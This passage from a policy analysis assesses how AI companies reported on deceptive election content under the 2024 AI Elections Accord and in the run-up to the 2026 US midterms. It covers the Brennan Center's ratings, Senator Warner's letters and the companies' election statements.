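Snap received "met" based on a single letter to Warner, which cited its twice-yearly transparency reports and its blog posts on how it approached deceptive AI election content. Those publications are relevant, and the accord did not require Snap to write about them repeatedly. But Snap was absent from the progress update and did not reply to the center's email. Neither omission lowered its rating, because the center kept only each company's best one.

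Microsoft, ElevenLabs and LG reported on all three occasions but got a lower rating. The composite rating for Commitment 6 does not include willingness to answer questions, which is also evidence of transparency, especially when the questioner intends to publish the reply. The center did, however, name and praise the six companies that had responded every time.

However, whether a company answered the center is a limited measure of its transparency. The center rated Google's email "met" for Commitment 6, although on the accord Google only referred back to the progress update. Amazon replied twice, but the center did not count anything in its replies as public transparency. It makes sense to judge separately whether a company answers and what it discloses. Google, OpenAI and TikTok do well on both measures, while Snap's published material looks better than its record of answering.

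### Other ways to assess disclosure

The Brennan Center relied on what companies submitted, which fits poorly with a commitment to inform the public. A company could publish a good report on its website and get no credit because it hadn't mentioned the report to Warner or the center. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which assessed the earlier promises to the Biden administration, instead scored 16 companies on publicly available information. It contrasted this method with previous work by journalists, who had relied on companies' brief replies. Scoring Commitment 6 on public information would have given Amazon credit for its published policies but LG none for presentations that the public could not see.

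Neither method can show whether the companies' statements are true. In its February 2025 article, Just Security argued that companies should give independent researchers better access to data on how people use their products and how the companies enforce their rules. Access had been getting worse. Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study what was spreading on its platforms, and X had made its data prohibitively expensive. With better access, researchers could have looked for election deepfakes themselves and compared what they found with the companies' reports.

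The Brennan Center recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent auditors, supervised by a board of experts from universities and civil society. It also wanted more detailed guidance on what companies should report, a larger role for civil society in drafting and evaluating such accords, and closer scrutiny from journalists and the public. It argued that even a better voluntary accord would be no substitute for enforceable regulation.

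An audit fund would address the study's greatest weakness, its reliance on the companies' own accounts. Auditors would still need to know what to count, which the accord's signatories never agreed on. In a June 2026 letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), civil society groups cited the center's study and asked for figures on the election-related problems companies had found and the action they had taken, broken down by the rule broken, the language of the content, and how the company learned of the problem.

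## Did companies keep reporting after the commitments ended?

The accord appears to have lapsed, but several signatories kept publishing election statements after 2024, each separately and each choosing what to include. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) surveyed what companies had published by 10 June 2026, almost five months before the vote. It described policies, provenance tools and some testing, but no enforcement figures.

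### The accord after 2024

The commitments ended less than two months before Germany's federal election of February 2025, one of several major votes that Just Security listed for that year. The Munich Security Conference, which had convened the signatories, continued the discussion into February 2025. According to the AI Elections Accord page on the conference's website, signatories met senior decision-makers in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. At the Munich conference the following February, the organisers and the Democracy and Culture Foundation held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections, with 25 participants from technology companies, government, universities and civil society. The page does not include the conclusions of either meeting.

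Searches in December 2026 found no renewal of the accord and no final report, and the latest progress update they found stops in September 2024. The signatories therefore seem never to have reported jointly on the last weeks before the 2024 US election. The conference still calls the 27 companies "current signatories", which could lead readers to think the commitments are still in force.

In June 2026, 24 civil rights, voting and other advocacy groups tried to revive the commitments. In an open letter published by Verified Voting, they asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections and to publish information on how they carried them out. Recommitting alone would not have achieved much, because a company could again satisfy Commitment 6 with a policy page. But the groups also asked all AI developers and platforms for transparency reports before and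 after the November elections, with detailed enforcement figures and some activity figures, such as how many people had asked a service for voting information.

A report before the vote would give election officials time to respond to problems, and a report afterwards would cover the busiest weeks. The groups separately urged platforms to step up their interventions from 90 days before the election until officials certified the results. If companies had also reported on that period, their figures would at least have covered the same dates, unlike those in the 2024 disclosures.

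### Warner's letters of 2026

On 16 March 2026 Warner wrote to 17 companies, which his office listed in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). Nine had signed the accord: Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap and TikTok. X had also signed, but Warner wrote instead to xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. The other seven were Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, Midjourney, Pinterest, Reddit and Synthesia.

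This list was in some ways better than the accord's, because it included Midjourney and more of the services where fakes can spread. But it left out Amazon and Stability AI, which both make image generators and had signed the accord.

Warner recommended six measures to companies that make AI and editing tools, and ten to platforms. He wanted the toolmakers to attach content credentials and visible watermarks, require resellers to do the same, and help journalists check suspicious media quickly. He wanted platforms to screen uploads for those credentials and watermarks, and to look for fakes that lack them. He also asked both groups to give victims of impersonation a clear way to report it.

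Most of these are actions for a company to take rather than information for it to publish. The main exception is a public database of AI-made or manipulated media that broke a platform's rules, with safeguards for the people depicted. Researchers could use it to judge for themselves whether the items were deceptive, which they cannot do when a company publishes only a total. The database would still omit fakes that the platform missed, and Warner proposed no equivalent for requests that image generators refuse.

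As in 2024, he did not ask for enforcement figures. This time he also asked no questions and set no deadline, writing only that he would "welcome your public commitment" to the measures. His office published the companies' replies in 2024, but its page for the March letter has none. Some companies may have answered privately.

Warner was blunter by the autumn. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*, reported on 21 October that the senator had sent 25 big technology companies a letter he described as "fairly testy". Warner accused them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI-made election fakes, and told reporters, "They have hugely failed at this." DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, probably covered the same letter the day before.

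Warner was 13 days from his own re-election vote. If he meant the accord, he overstated the companies' promise, because they had committed only to "seeking to" address deceptive content appropriately. But without enforcement figures, the public had little way to test his accusation, and a company that had done well could not easily rebut it.

### What the companies published by June

Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its election plans on 27 May. According to Bernard, the company said it would use the non-profit Democracy Works for information on voting procedures and the Associated Press for results. It also described putting C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark in generated media, and offered a public tool that checks images for both. It had an investigations team and regularly reported on the influence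 operations it disrupted.

OpenAI was less clear about its rules on campaigning. Its election statement prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, which suggests that campaigns could use its products in other ways. But Bernard pointed out that OpenAI's formal policy still banned "any use" for political campaigning.

Anthropic described in some detail its tests of whether its models complied with legitimate and illegitimate election requests. Some tests covered models running campaigns autonomously. The company tested the models before adding system prompts (standing instructions that accompany a model in use) and monitoring, so the results describe the underlying model, and the finished product might be harder to misuse. As in 2024, the tests did not measure actual misuse and mostly went beyond the accord's definition.

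Google had updated its elections page, which covers its search and advertising policies and YouTube's rules on election misinformation. Politicians could now use a YouTube tool that detects their likeness in videos. But Bernard found nothing on the page about how Google prevents people from making deceptive content with Gemini, the image generator Nano Banana, or the video generator Veo. The page also referred to a feature for checking Gemini's answers, though Google appeared to have retired that feature.

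In its recent bulletin on influence operations, Google did not mention any campaigns that used its own generative AI. It may have found none, or it may have found some and not reported them there. The bulletin would have been more useful if Google had stated which.

Meta's statement had a similar gap. It described labelling AI-made advertising, using C2PA metadata to identify AI content in ordinary posts, and disrupting deceptive influence campaigns. It gave no information about safeguards to stop its Meta AI products or Llama models from producing deceptive content, although Llama's terms of use prohibit creating disinformation.

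Microsoft did not appear to have updated its election information, although in 2024 it had reported on all three occasions and published more activity figures than most signatories. Warner's March letter encouraged it to do so again but contained no questions for it to answer.

The table classifies what Bernard described for these five companies.

| Company | Policies | Tests | Enforcement figures |
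|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars scaled campaign messaging; accepts no political ads this cycle | Measures political bias | None described; refers to regular threat reports |
| Anthropic | Bars a range of election misuse and misinformation | Measures responses to election requests and political even-handedness | None described |
| Google | Restricts manipulated media in search and ads; YouTube election rules | None described | None described |
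| Meta | Labels AI-made ads; bars electoral interference | None described | None described |
| Microsoft | No update for 2026 | No update for 2026 | No update for 2026 |

Among the smaller signatories, ElevenLabs and Snap had election policies and some relevant safeguards, while xAI had no clear election policies. Bernard found no statement on generative AI in the midterms from any other major platform, including TikTok, which in 2024 had reported its removals of AI content on a separate web page.

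OpenAI, Google and Meta could have reported what they had removed or refused during the primaries, which were already under way, though it would be unfair to expect plans written by June to include results from the November election. Bernard also noted that in 2024 companies had published several important statements later in the year, and he hoped for more before November.

### What changed before the vote

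The most specific later disclosure came from OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report the company published in October on an Iranian operation. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to place almost 100 fake news stories by seven made-up reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories.

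These numbers give a good idea of one operation's size and method, but not of how many others OpenAI found or missed. Written articles also fall outside the accord's definition, so a company could have left this case out of a report on Commitment 6.

Ahmed, who co-wrote the Brennan Center's study of the accord, tested popular chatbots with his colleagues between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves. A company's list of provenance tools can hide this kind of failure. OpenAI can accurately say that it marks its images and offers a checker, but a voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real still gets no reliable answer.

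In August a coalition of 18 lawmakers wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask for more transparency, according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). They asked how the company's staffing and budget for election integrity compared with 2020 and 2024. This was a better question than any Warner had asked about resources, because Meta could not answer it properly by citing its total of 40,000 safety and security workers. The lawmakers also asked how Meta enforced its rules on AI-made political content outside advertising.

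One of their complaints was that Meta had ended its third-party fact-checking programme and now relied on notes written by users. This change also limits what Meta can disclose. In 2024 it could have published the number of posts that its US fact-checking partners had rated "Altered", but it no longer has that figure.

On election day, 3 November, Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that leading AI developers had set up war rooms, a practice he described as "an old playbook". A war room may help a company react quickly, but the public learns little from it unless the company later reports what the staff found and did. Such reports can come quickly, as in 2024, when OpenAI published its count of refused image requests three days after the US vote.

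Anyone compiling such a count for 2026 would also face the harder problem of whether to include deepfakes that political campaigns released openly. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* described two examples. A Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts had released a radio ad with a synthetic version of Governor Maura Healey's voice, and the Senate Republicans' official account had posted an attack ad with a deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico. A platform might label such an ad, remove it or leave it alone, so its enforcement figures would mean little unless it explained whether it counted labelled campaign ads as deceptive.

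### Legal requirements

The available accounts of the companies' election reporting do not mention a law that required it. Biometric Update, covering Warner's March letter, wrote that there was no comprehensive federal framework and that Congress was still debating election-related AI measures while states adopted their own. Warner referred to "a patchwork of state laws" but cited none that require these companies to report how they handle deceptive election content.

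OpenAI endorsed two federal bills, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Bernard observed that neither appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce deceptive media. If he is right, the bills would not require OpenAI to disclose anything more.

Congressional committees may have more success. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, noted that Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. They track the technology investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue, and one of their categories covers platforms, privacy and elections. A committee could subpoena removal counts and internal reviews that companies have not volunteered. It would have to request them specifically, which Warner did not do, and then publish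 what it received.
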